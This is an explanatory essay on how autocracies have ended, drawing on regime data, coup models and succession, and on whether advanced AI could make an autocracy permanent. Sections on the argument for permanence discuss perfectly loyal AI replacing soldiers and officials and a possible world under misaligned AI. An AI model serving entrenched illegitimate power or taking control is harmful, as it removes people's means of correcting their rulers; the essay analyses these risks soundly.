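# How Autocracies Have Ended, and Whether Advanced AI Could Make One Permanent

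## What it means for an autocracy to end, and why permanence is in question

An autocracy is a government whose leaders do not win office in reasonably free and fair competitive elections. Absolute monarchies, military juntas, one-party states and personal dictatorships all count. Autocrats' own officers have overthrown them, crowds have driven them out, and foreign armies have defeated them. Many others have died in office and been succeeded by someone with different ideas. Since the early 2000s, some economists, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have asked whether new technology, especially advanced AI, could stop autocracies from ending in these ways and make a future one permanent.

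The economist Bryan Caplan posed the question early and clearly, first in a preview on the economics website Econlib (2005) and then in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He wrote about totalitarian states, which set out to remake human behaviour through terror and control of nearly everything. They have a single party under one leader and an official ideology, and they control the police, the press, the army and the economy. The main cases are the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century.

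The totalitarian regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao did not last very long in their extreme form. Hitler's Reich fell after less than thirteen years. Soviet killing dropped steeply after Stalin died in 1953, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death in 1976. Caplan asked whether this short duration was "inherent or accidental". If something in totalitarian rule makes it break down, later regimes of this kind should break down too. If these regimes ended through bad luck and avoidable mistakes, a later one could learn from the mistakes and stay in power.

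Caplan attributes the end of totalitarian regimes mostly to accident. He argues that only military defeat removed the Nazis, and that a more cautious Hitler, following the less aggressive policy his generals wanted, would probably have died in office, as Stalin and Mao did. Stalin and Mao were also very secure when their regimes performed worst, with millions starving, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that misery brings totalitarian states down. Caplan admits that the evidence is thin, since there are few cases and he treats the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation. His claim that Hitler faced no serious internal opposition also overlooks the army officers who tried to kill him in July 1944, though the war was going badly by then. Caplan thought technology might fix the weak point of totalitarian rule,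 which he saw as succession, and he estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and last a thousand more.

Caplan's question about why totalitarian regimes have been short-lived applies to only some autocracies. Persuasion's *James Loxton on Democracies and Dictators* credits the Spanish sociologist Juan Linz with the distinction between totalitarian and authoritarian regimes. Linz had lived under Franco and saw that Franco's Spain was plainly not a democracy, yet was quite different from Nazi Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union. Caplan notes that authoritarian governments have been quite durable and arguably remain the most common kind, so most autocracies have no short life to explain. China is harder to classify. By Caplan's reckoning, totalitarian rule there ended soon after Mao's death, but the Communist Party has governed the country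 throughout, so whether an autocracy ended depends on whether one counts the end of totalitarian rule or the end of the party's rule.

### Leaders, regimes and spells

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) offers the most useful way to count the ends of autocracies. Its data set covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people, and distinguishes three lengths of time. A leader's tenure is the time one person holds supreme power. A regime lasts as long as the same basic rules, formal and informal, determine which group leaders come from and who shapes policy. An autocratic spell is an unbroken run of autocratic years in one country, regardless of who is in power or under what rules.

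Iran shows that a ruler's tenure or a regime can end while the spell of autocracy continues. Reza Shah Pahlavi founded a monarchy there in 1925, and his son Mohammad Reza Shah succeeded him. The 1979 revolution replaced the monarchy with a theocracy led by a cleric called the Supreme Leader. The new rulers arrested most of the Shah's powerful men who were still in the country. Ruhollah Khomeini was the first Supreme Leader and Ali Khamenei the second. On 28 February 2026 US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei, and on 8 March, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026), the Assembly of Experts chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. Iran has had five rulers and two regimes since 1925, with no democracy between them. Four tenures and one regime have ended, but the spell has not.

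The latest change is a little harder to classify than that count suggests. Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since his selection, and *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that he did not send even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) describes a group of military, clerical and civilian figures who have led decision-making since the killing. If commanders of the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's own military force, have displaced the clerics, a later scholar might date the end of a regime to 2026. But Geddes and colleagues already count Guard leaders among the elite that has dominated Iran since 1979, so a shift of power within that elite would probably not count as the end of a regime.

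Their rules for dating the end of a regime are fairly strict. A regime ends when someone other than the incumbent or an ally of the incumbent wins a competitive election and takes office. It also ends when a coup, uprising, civil war, invasion or other use of force ousts the government and one with different rules replaces it, or when the ruling group itself markedly changes the rules, so that leaders or policymakers come from a different group. A coup therefore may or may not end a regime. If one general replaces another from the same inner circle, only the leader has changed. But if officers from one ethnic group overthrow a junta dominated by another, the regime has changed too, even though soldiers still rule.

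When an autocrat loses power, the regime may survive under a new leader, give way to democracy, or be replaced by another autocracy. After Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over and the Egyptian regime survived. After Zine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in January 2011, members of the elite that had supported him helped move the country toward democracy. After the Shah of Iran fell, a new autocracy took over. Since the Second World War, about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies have ended the regime, and more than half of regime breakdowns have produced another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes have led to democracy.

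Mixing up the three measures produces large errors. Geddes and colleagues calculate that treating each change of leader as the end of a regime underestimates the stability of autocracies by about 50 percent, and that counting only democratization overestimates their survival by 100 percent. Adam Przeworski and his coauthors concluded in *Democracy and Development* that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. But they had measured spells, which do not end when one dictatorship replaces another, so their result showed only that crises do not make democracy more likely.

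"Permanent autocracy" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean one ruler who never leaves, which would require at least a cure for ageing. It could mean a regime that outlasts every ruler. Or it could mean an endless series of juntas that overthrow one another and never hold a fair election, which requires no stability at the top. Most of the worry about AI concerns a permanent regime, with the immortal ruler as a special case.

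### Why it matters that rule can end

An ending limits the harm an autocracy does. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had, released most of the slave labourers and let Alexander Solzhenitsyn publish some of his writing. Deng in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. Neither man brought democracy, and both countries' ruling parties stayed in power, but the change of leader still did a great deal of good. One reader of Caplan's post on Econlib called mortality a mercy because it limits how much evil a person can do.

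The same reasoning applies to rulers who mean well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that entrenching any set of values could curtail moral progress, because today's values have defects that people have yet to notice or agree on. A benevolent autocrat's badly wrong belief does limited damage if a successor can drop it, but if nobody ever can, the damage keeps growing for as long as the regime lasts. Caplan went further and suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than human extinction.

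*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over their civilization and also permanently lose every realistic means of regaining it. This could happen even if they were numerous and prosperous. On this view, a harsh regime that people could still overthrow is a smaller long-run danger than a comfortable one that they could not.

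The end of an autocracy does not guarantee improvement, since another autocracy often follows. Stability is also not always bad. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the most detailed case that very long-lived institutions are feasible, points out that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. The main objection to a permanent autocracy is that it would remove the means of correcting mistakes, including the ruler's own, whereas a stable democracy is supposed to preserve those means.

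### The argument for a permanent autocracy

The argument uses three terms from AI research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Lock-in is a state in which some important feature of the future is very likely to persist for a very long time. *What is lock-in?* collects several definitions, including the physicist Jess Riedel's, in which a single decision-making agency, run by AGI and with values that do not change, sits at the top of the world order.

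With these terms the argument is short:

1. Past autocracies fell through a fairly small number of identifiable causes.
2. Advanced AI, perhaps with medicine that slows ageing, could remove those causes.
3. No other cause would bring such a regime down within any period that matters.
4. So a future autocracy might not fall.

The claim about causes needs a nearly complete list of them. Caplan borrows one from George Orwell's *1984*, which gives four ways a ruling group can fall: outsiders conquer it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group forms beneath it, or it loses the confidence and the will to govern. Orwell wrote that a ruling class that guarded against all four would stay in power permanently. Geddes and colleagues record the more concrete event that ended each regime: a lost election, a coup, an uprising, an insurgency, an invasion, or a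 change the regime made to its own rules. These events come at the end of a longer process. An economic crisis may lead to a coup in one country and street protests in another, so a ruler who makes coups impossible may not have removed their underlying cause.

The claim that AI could make an autocracy permanent rests on the fact that rulers have always needed people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) observes that states have always had some interest in preserving themselves, and that their dependence on human populations has kept this interest in check. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and taxpayers can stop working. AI that did all their work would weaken that check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime can hardly ensure that its human supporters stay loyal, but it could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce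 with fresh copies. For this to work, the AI must be capable enough to replace the people, loyal to the ruler from the start, and able to stay loyal as circumstances change. The ruler must also obtain it before rivals use something similar against him.

Critics dispute the loyalty requirement. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that in the longer term AI will make authoritarian states less secure. AI agents can move across borders, they may develop in ways that nobody can predict or align, and the secret police cannot frighten them into confessing or complying. Such states would also face a growing number of citizens who resented being made redundant by AI. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that humanity currently knows less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling humans, and that alignment remains unsolved, though it expects that enough time and effort would solve it. It adds that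 if people keep building more capable systems without solving alignment, the likely result is a world under misaligned AI. That would be bad for the autocrat, but it would not return power to the people he had ruled.

Whether removing causes of collapse would make an autocracy permanent depends on how far it lowers the hazard rate, which is the chance that a regime (or a leader) still in power falls during the next year. Among regimes with a hazard rate of 5 percent, half are gone after 13 or 14 years, a span called the half-life. Now suppose AI removes causes that account for four of the five percentage points. The half-life rises to about 69 years, but fewer than one regime in 20,000 would last a thousand years. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a hazard rate below about one in 1.4 million. These figures assume a constant rate, and a regime that grew steadily harder to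 topple could last much longer than its early hazard rate implies. Even so, AI would have to remove very nearly all the causes of collapse to make an autocracy permanent, since removing most of them would only make it long-lived.

Of the causes that end autocracies, foreign states are the hardest for a ruler to remove, because they lie outside the ruler's territory. Caplan thought totalitarian rule would be far more stable if no freer country existed to compare it with or to outgrow it, so he regarded world government as the main political danger. The boldest claim in *AGI and Lock-in*, that an AGI-based institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years, is similarly conditional. It assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the power to defend itself, so it does not cover a single country that automates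 its police.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is not at issue. He may well be right, but a regime that lasted 100,000 years would still have existed for about twenty times as long as writing has.

*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about what would be feasible, not how probable it is. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill calls it fairly likely that events with extremely persistent effects, including the creation of AGI-enforced institutions, will occur within our lifetimes. In his summary of that paper, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he says he is not very confident that such events will occur, but thinks they are likely enough to make steering them worthwhile.

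## How long autocracies and their rulers have lasted

Autocrats who have lost power to rivals or opponents since the Second World War had ruled for about seven years on average. Their regimes lasted about twice as long, and the unbroken spells of autocracy in their countries lasted about twice as long as the regimes. These figures are a measure of the instability that AI would have to remove to make an autocracy permanent.

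The typical lengths of a ruler's tenure, a regime and an unbroken spell of autocracy are consistent with each other. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes end the regime, so a regime has a little over two rulers on average. Two rulers at seven years each make about 14 years, which is also the median length of a regime in the data of Geddes and colleagues. Most regimes that break down are replaced by another autocracy, so an average spell contains more than two regimes. The median spell lasts 28 years on one widely used measure of democracy and 23 on another.

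### Counting regimes since 1946

Geddes and colleagues date the start of an autocratic regime to when somebody takes power by a route other than a reasonably fair, competitive election or lawful succession to an elected leader. An election counts only if at least a tenth of the population could vote. A regime also begins when an elected government changes the rules to limit competition, for instance by arresting opposition politicians, or when the army allows an election but bars a party that many people would have voted for. They classify years of anarchy, foreign occupation or provisional government on the way to democracy separately from autocracy.

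The data consist of 4,587 country-years, one for each country in each year. Of the 280 regimes, 54 were still in power in 2010. If all the country-years are years of autocratic rule, which seems likely given how many there are, then 226 regimes fell in 4,587 years of rule, a hazard rate of just under 5 percent a year. This is a crude average, but the median duration is close to the half-life at that rate.

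Dividing falls by years in power also accounts for regimes that had not yet fallen. A regime still in power after 40 years adds 40 years to the total and no fall. Averaging only the lifespans of regimes that have ended would leave it out and make autocracies look shorter-lived than they are.

### From yearly rates to half-lives

If a regime has the same chance h of falling every year, its chance of surviving any one year is 1 − h, and its chance of surviving t years in a row is (1 − h)^t. The half-life is the value of t that makes this second chance one half, which is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h), where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2 percent a year the half-life is about 34 years, and at 13 percent it is about 5. The average lifetime is longer, about 1/h or 50 years at 2 percent, because a few regimes last very long and pull the average up.

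Geddes and colleagues give separate rates for monarchies, which a royal family controls, and for military regimes, in which a group of officers rules and can restrain its leader. The half-lives and survival chances below are calculated from those rates, assuming each rate stays constant.

| | Chance of losing power in a year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchies | about 2% | 34 years | 60% |
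| Individual monarchs | about 5% | 13 to 14 years | 28% |
| Military regimes | about 13% | 5 years | 3% |
| Individual military rulers | 16% to 20% | 3 to 4 years | about 1% or less |
| All autocratic regimes | just under 5% | 14 years | 28% |

The rates for individual rulers leave out natural death and foreign invasion, so a monarch's chance of reigning for 25 years is lower than 28 percent.

Regimes run by a dominant party resemble monarchies in that they last much longer than their leaders, though their leaders change slightly more often than monarchs do. Geddes and colleagues found that party regimes and monarchies typically last about as long as a whole spell of autocracy. If that means a median of about 23 years, about 3 percent of them fall each year. In personalist regimes one man, whether an officer or a civilian, controls policy and appointments, and he and his regime usually fall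 together. One exception is the Duvalier regime in Haiti, where a son took over from his father. Military and personalist regimes together have a median life of eight years, which means about 8 percent fall each year if the rate is constant. Since military regimes fall at 13 percent a year, personalist ones probably fall more slowly than that, but still faster than monarchies and party regimes.

A dictator who relied on loyal AI systems instead of a party, family or officer corps would be running a personalist regime, and historically those have not been very durable. For such a regime to last, the AI systems would have to replace the soldiers and police, and also the party or family that carries a regime from one ruler to the next.

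The differences between types depend partly on how Geddes and colleagues defined each type. Idi Amin of Uganda was a general, but they class his rule as personalist because he shut most of the army out of decisions. An officer who jails or kills his rivals and then rules alone may therefore leave the military category, leaving behind the regimes whose leaders never became that secure. This sorting may account for some of the 13 percent. Another data set, by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland, classes a regime as military if its leader ever served in the armed forces, and so counts more than twice as many years of military rule.

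The rate for monarchies is uncertain because there were so few of them. Twelve fell during the period and seven survived it. With only 12 falls, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 3.5 percent, and the half-life from about 20 to 67 years.

What replaces a fallen autocracy also varies with its type. Over the whole period, only military regimes gave way to democracy more often than to another autocracy. Of the three main types, personalist regimes gave way to democracy least often. Nepal is the only country where a monarchy gave way to democracy. Democracy has become a more common outcome since the Cold War. Between 1990 and 2010, it followed about two in three breakdowns of party regimes and about half of those of personalist regimes. Military rule thus tends to be short and often ends in democracy. Countries ruled by monarchs tend to stay autocratic for a long time, because their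 regimes seldom fall and democracy seldom follows when they do.

### Regimes since the French Revolution

Sixty-five years is a short period for judging how long regimes can last. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, in 197 countries, colonies and semi-independent territories from 1789 to 2016.

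Regime breakdowns have come in waves. A statistical model that looks for years when the average frequency of breakdown shifted fitted the data best with four such years: 1798, 1881, 1913 and 1995. Breakdowns were frequent from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995, and much rarer between 1881 and 1913 and after 1995. In 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, about 20 percent of the regimes in the data broke down, and the years just after each world war came close to that. Between 1880 and the First World War, the yearly figure was between 1 and 5 percent.

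About 50 of the 65 years that Geddes and colleagues studied fall within the second wave, when decolonization and the Cold War brought down many regimes that might have survived in a quieter time. The 5 percent average may therefore be too high for the present, and the half-life of 14 years too short, though both may be about right for a century that contains another world war.

Djuve and colleagues record relatively few breakdowns since 1995, but this is weak evidence that autocracies now last longer, because their data include democracies and an earlier lull, from 1881 to 1913, was followed by a wave of breakdowns that lasted 80 years. The mix of autocracies has also changed. Military regimes, which have the highest failure rate, became much rarer from the 1980s on, and their decline would lower the average failure rate even if no kind of autocracy had become harder to topple. Personalist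 regimes have become more common, which raises the average.

The 54 autocracies that had survived to 2010 were not especially safe either. At least four had fallen by 2014, in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen, and Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell in December 2024. So there is decent evidence that regimes in general have broken down less often since 1995, but much weaker evidence that a given kind of autocracy has become more durable.

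Djuve and colleagues define a regime much as Geddes and colleagues do, but they count smaller rule changes as the end of a regime. For example, they record a new regime when a country with genuine elections extends the vote from men to everyone. For the countries and years that both data sets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 periods of democracy, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes. Regimes last roughly half as long in Djuve and colleagues' data.

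In Iran, for example, Geddes and colleagues count the Pahlavi monarchy as one regime, while Djuve and colleagues divide it into three, with breaks at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Djuve and colleagues also add a fourth regime for the eleven weeks between the Shah's flight in January 1979 and the declaration of the Islamic Republic. They put a break at 1953 because the coup removed an elected prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, who held real power. That is reasonable for studying how Iran was governed. But the coup left the Shah with more power than before, so it would be odd to count it as a failure of autocracy. The count by Geddes and colleagues is probably better for studying whether an autocracy could be permanent.

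Counting too coarsely can also make regimes seem to last longer than they did. Military men ruled Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, and a data set based only on the leader's background would show one long regime. Geddes and colleagues count three: a populist alliance of soldiers and civilians under René Barrientos, a junta of senior commanders after his death in 1969, and the personal rule of Hugo Banzer, who seized power in 1971.

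Regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features break down more often than regimes that are fully one or the other, whichever of the two data sets is used to identify breakdowns. Using data for 1789 to 2014, Djuve and colleagues estimate that the risk is highest at about 0.3 on a democracy index that runs from 0 to 1. The odds of breakdown there are about double those of a regime at zero with the same income, growth, population and age. A closed autocracy is therefore more likely to last long than one that allows some real competition.

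### Whether the risk changes with age

The half-lives above would be too short for old regimes if the hazard rate fell with age, and too long if it rose. The evidence on how the rate changes with age differs among modern regimes, individual rulers and premodern states.

Modern regimes seem to be most fragile when they are young. Djuve and colleagues take this idea from the political scientist Milan Svolik, and their models let the risk of breakdown vary with the time since the last one. The usual explanation is that regimes consolidate as rulers learn who is loyal, remove rivals and build up a police force. But the average risk can fall with age even if no regime becomes safer, because the most fragile regimes tend to break down first.

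If half of all new regimes have a constant 13 percent chance of ending each year and the other half a constant 2 percent chance, the average rate starts at 7.5 percent. After 20 years, only 6 percent of the fragile regimes are left, against 67 percent of the sturdy ones, and the average among survivors is a little under 3 percent. The average has fallen because most of the fragile regimes have ended, even though no individual regime has become safer. Whether or not regimes consolidate, then, an old regime is more likely to survive than a new one. But a new ruler will grow safer by holding on only if regimes really do consolidate.

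The longest series on individual rulers covers Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, a talk by Haywood on joint work with Estate Khmaladze and Ray Brownrigg, found that their reigns ended at a constant rate of about 6.7 percent a year, a half-life of 10 years, however long the emperor had ruled. This is surprising because the risk of death rises with age, so something else must have made the early years of a reign more dangerous than an emperor's age alone would suggest.

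European reigns were similarly steady in length over a shorter time. *Survival and longevity of European rulers*, which covers 1354 to the twentieth century, found that the length of rule was about the same across three periods for the continent as a whole, though it fell in the south and west. Rulers in western and northern Europe came to the throne at older ages in the later periods, so living longer did not lengthen their reigns.

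Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied about 40 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found that an empire's chance of collapse did not depend on its age. The empires lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *the fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. At a constant rate, that means about a 0.45 percent chance of collapse each year and a half-life of about 150 years, several times longer than a modern monarchy's. But an empire can outlast many changes of regime, so its lifespan is closer to a country's than to a ruling group's.

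*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) used a larger sample, of 324 states, and found that a state's risk of ending did depend on its age. The risk rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed, then levelled off. The study used survival analysis, a method from medicine, to work out how many of the states that reached each age ended soon afterwards. The sample stops at 1800, partly because many later states still exist and partly because modern states behave differently, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). The website Resilience reports that a second database, with 291 societies, gave similar results.

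The disagreement may arise partly because forty empires are probably too few to distinguish a constant risk from a slowly rising one. The larger data set may also have missed many early failures. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes how Kemp and Oscar Rousham built the collection that supplied the 324 states. To qualify, a state needed institutions that could work without relying on the ruler's charisma, and it had to rule continuously over more than one city. A conqueror's realm that fell apart at his death would fail the first test. These criteria are sensible, but they exclude some of the shortest-lived states, which makes young states look safer than they were. Short-lived states also leave fewer records, which would affect both databases.

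Kemp also acknowledges that the dates are rough and that an "end" can mean either the full collapse of a society or just a change of dynasty or political form, such as Rome's shift from Republic to Empire. The ageing pattern may therefore partly reflect the ageing of dynasties rather than states.

Co-author Chi Xu says in a Washington State University release on the study that Chinese dynasties over the past two thousand years had an upper limit of about 300 years. This is weaker evidence of ageing than it looks. Kemp cites a study of 22 Chinese dynasties between 221 BCE and 1912 CE, which would have averaged about 97 years each had they ruled one after another. If the risk of ending had stayed constant throughout a dynasty's life, with that average, all 22 would end within 300 years about a third of the time. Some dynasties overlapped, so the true average was higher and this probability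 is somewhat lower, but the limit could still be due to chance.

The findings on modern regimes and on premodern states can both be right. Half of modern regimes end within 14 years, so the post-war data mostly cover a regime's early years, while Scheffer and colleagues describe premodern states over two centuries. A regime's risk of ending might fall for a few decades as it consolidates, then rise as problems build up. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that these problems include environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population. It isn't obvious that loyal AI police would fix any of these, and they might make it easier to extract wealth.

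### The oldest cases

Very old regimes matter most to the question of permanence, but the data contain few of them. The data begin in 1946 and cover at most 65 years of any regime. They include regimes founded earlier only if those regimes still existed in 1946, so they include the Iranian monarchy founded in 1925 but not a monarchy founded that year that fell in 1940. Measuring the older regimes from their founding therefore overstates how long regimes of their generation lasted. The yearly rates avoid this problem because they count only the years from 1946 on, but they are not evidence of the risk for a regime two centuries old.

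Both main collections also omit some of the longest-lived autocracies. Brunei's ruling family goes back about 600 years, although Britain controlled much of the country's affairs for about 100 of them. Geddes and colleagues leave Brunei out because it has fewer than a million people, and Kemp leaves it out because its dates or its status as a state were too uncertain. For the same reason, he omits the Venetian Empire and the Papal States, which each lasted about a thousand years.

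If empires collapse at the constant rate that fits Arbesman's data, about one in a hundred would last a thousand years, so among several hundred states a few should last that long by luck. Such cases therefore do not show that some autocracies escape the ordinary risks. The long-lived autocracies did not depend on long-lived rulers either. The Papal States survived for about eleven centuries, with interruptions, under elected popes, most of whom held office for less than ten years.

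## Removal by insiders: coups and splits in the ruling group

Most autocrats forced out of power since the Second World War lost it to people who worked for them. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 316 autocrats who lost office unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes rulers who died naturally or left through an established procedure, such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. Svolik could establish how 303 of them fell.

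| How the ruler lost power | Rulers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls all 205 removals by insiders coups, whether or not soldiers carried them out. He includes both the overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah by officers in Ghana in 1966 and the replacement of Khrushchev with Leonid Brezhnev by party colleagues in 1964. A count of military coups alone would be lower. The 68 percent also applies only to rulers who fell unconstitutionally. McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, notes that these were roughly two thirds of the autocrats in Svolik's data, so insiders removed about 45 percent of all the autocrats.

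The categories overlap too. In December 1989 crowds in Romania demanded that Nicolae Ceaușescu step down, and he ordered the security forces to disperse them. When protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and he was arrested within three days. Svolik counts this as a popular uprising, but Ceaușescu might well have survived if his generals had stayed with him.

Other data sets give quite different totals. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, the Archigos data on national leaders contain only about 145 irregular exits from 1945 to 2015, and coups make up more than half of them. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne record 245 removals by coup from 1950 to 2024. These totals differ too much to treat either as exact, and they include elected leaders as well as autocrats. But in both Archigos and Svolik's data, coups are the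 most common way for a leader to lose power irregularly.

### Why no ruler rules alone

A dictator depends on other people to hold the weapons, command the troops and handle the money, so McGovern describes his power as indirect. Svolik uses the term "ruling coalition" for the allies whose support keeps a regime in power. Hafez al-Assad of Syria spent his last years building one for his son Bashar from old comrades-in-arms, business leaders and officials of the ruling Baath Party.

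A ruler gives his allies money, posts and influence in return for this support. Svolik points out that dictatorships have no independent authority to hold a ruler or his allies to their promises, and that either side can turn to violence. An ally whom the ruler cheats can either submit or try to remove him.

The influential selectorate theory of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors implies that a ruler who keeps paying his allies should stay in power indefinitely, even without new technology. As McGovern summarizes it, the allies stay loyal because they know from experience that the ruler keeps his promises. They cannot know this about a challenger, who would have no more money to share. Real rulers may still fall because money runs short, because allies mistake a smaller payment for a sign that the ruler is keeping too much, or because they decide that someone more competent would leave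 them more to share.

### From private discontent to a coup

A coup usually starts with a grievance that an officer or minister keeps to himself. He may have lost a post or fear losing one, or he may think the ruler is losing a war. He does not know how many of his colleagues agree, because they all have reason to look loyal. Asking them is dangerous, since a colleague who reports the conversation can expect a reward.

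An officer who knows that others are unhappy still has to judge whether they will act. Suppose that joining a successful coup brings him a gain g, joining a failed one brings him a loss l, and staying out brings neither. If p is the chance of success, joining benefits him on average only if p × g is greater than (1 − p) × l, which means p must be greater than l / (g + l). If the loss would be four times the gain, he should join only if the chance of success is above 80 percent.

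A coup's chance of success depends largely on what other officers do, and they are all making the same calculation. If everyone expects the rest to stay loyal, the chance is low and nobody acts, however much they dislike the ruler. If everyone expects the rest to join, the chance is high, and even officers with only a mild grievance join. A widely hated ruler can therefore be safe for years and then fall in a morning, even though nobody's opinion of him has changed.

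The political scientist Naunihal Singh has argued that coups often depend more on these expectations than on the number of troops on each side. This would explain why plotters rush to broadcast that they have already won. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa coups* reports that in December 2025 soldiers in Benin announced they had ousted President Patrice Talon, while his entourage insisted he was safe and the army was regaining control. Officers elsewhere in the country had to decide which account to believe. The attempt failed after regional forces and the Nigerian air force intervened, according to ADF Magazine.

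Niger had a similar struggle on 29 August 2026, when soldiers mutinied against General Abdourahamane Tiani's junta. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that some of them tried to enter the presidential palace and that state television went off the air for just over an hour. When it returned, the junta used it to announce that loyal forces were regaining control, and later to show captured mutineers live. But the mutineers held out at an air base until Russian troops attacked them from the ground and the air, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026), so expectations probably did not decide the outcome.

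A ruler who learns of a plot in time can arrest the plotters first. In Mali, after a reported coup attempt in August 2025, the junta arrested two generals and more than fifty other military personnel. The ruler and his allies therefore each have a reason to strike early, and a false rumour can set off a purge or a coup that neither side wanted. Svolik argues that regular meetings of a politburo or ruling council reduce this danger, because allies who watch the ruler make decisions are less likely to misread them. They can also quickly notice if he starts to take more than his agreed share of power.

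### How a ruler escapes his allies' control

Allies can protect their share of power only by threatening to replace the ruler. Svolik's earlier article, *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, models a ruler who can use his position to take power from his allies, and allies who try to deter him by threatening a coup. Because a coup may fail, the allies will not risk one over every small loss. A ruler who takes a little at a time, by replacing one commander or taking over one ministry, may get away with it. Each success weakens the allies and makes a coup less likely to work.

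If this goes on long enough, the ruler becomes too powerful for his allies to threaten. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat. In a contested autocracy, the allies can still remove the ruler, so he has to take account of them. Stalin had to bargain with other party leaders until the purges of the 1930s. Historians date a similar change in Mao's rule to about 1958.

Few rulers make this change, because every step risks provoking a coup. In a hypothetical case where a ruler needed five steps and each carried a 20 percent risk, he would get through all five about one time in three. The same reasoning explains why Svolik expects personal autocracy to be rare but to appear in dictatorships of every kind.

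McGovern examines how purges produce this result. A purge removes some of the ruler's own powerful supporters, so he becomes weaker in absolute terms. But it also destroys the networks of trust through which his allies could have organized against him, and the people who replace the purged supporters depend on him for everything they have. If his side held 60 of 100 guns before the purge and 40 of the remaining 50 after it, he has fewer guns, but his share has risen from 60% to 80%. Stalin, for example, first removed Leon Trotsky's left wing of the party, then Nikolai Bukharin's right wing, and then many of the old revolutionaries.

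In Svolik's data, as reported by McGovern, the median autocrat between 1946 and 2008 held power for three and a half years and the mean was 7.2 years. Only about one in ten lasted 20 years or more, including Stalin, Castro and Muammar Gaddafi. McGovern argues that betraying their allies helped such men to last. The long careers of successful purgers are weak evidence for this on their own, since dictators whose purges provoked coups would be counted among the rulers with short tenures. McGovern accepts that purging makes a coup more likely in the short term, and claims only that it protects those who survive.

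So some rulers have already come close to eliminating the threat from insiders, and none kept power permanently. Svolik observes that established autocrats usually leave power for reasons unrelated to their allies. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Gaddafi, and a stroke killed Stalin.

Measures that keep a ruler in office can also shorten the life of his regime. *Dilemmas of Dictatorial Rule* (Grundholm, 2020) gives the example of Mexico, where the Institutional Revolutionary Party barred presidents from re-election and so changed its leader every six years. Scholars credit this rule with helping the regime last as long as it did. In Egypt, Mubarak's refusal to step down during the 2011 protests hastened the end of his regime. Syria is an exception. Coups overthrew three rulers there in the nine years before Hafez al-Assad took power in 1970, but he ruled for 30 years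 and passed the presidency to his son.

### What protection against coups costs

Able subordinates are both useful and dangerous to a ruler. In a 2011 model by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, a competent minister is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler will succeed, and so better at choosing when to change sides. A ruler who feels insecure may therefore prefer mediocre ministers. Habib Bourguiba of Tunisia made Ben Ali, an experienced security officer, his prime minister in 1987, and Ben Ali removed him within weeks.

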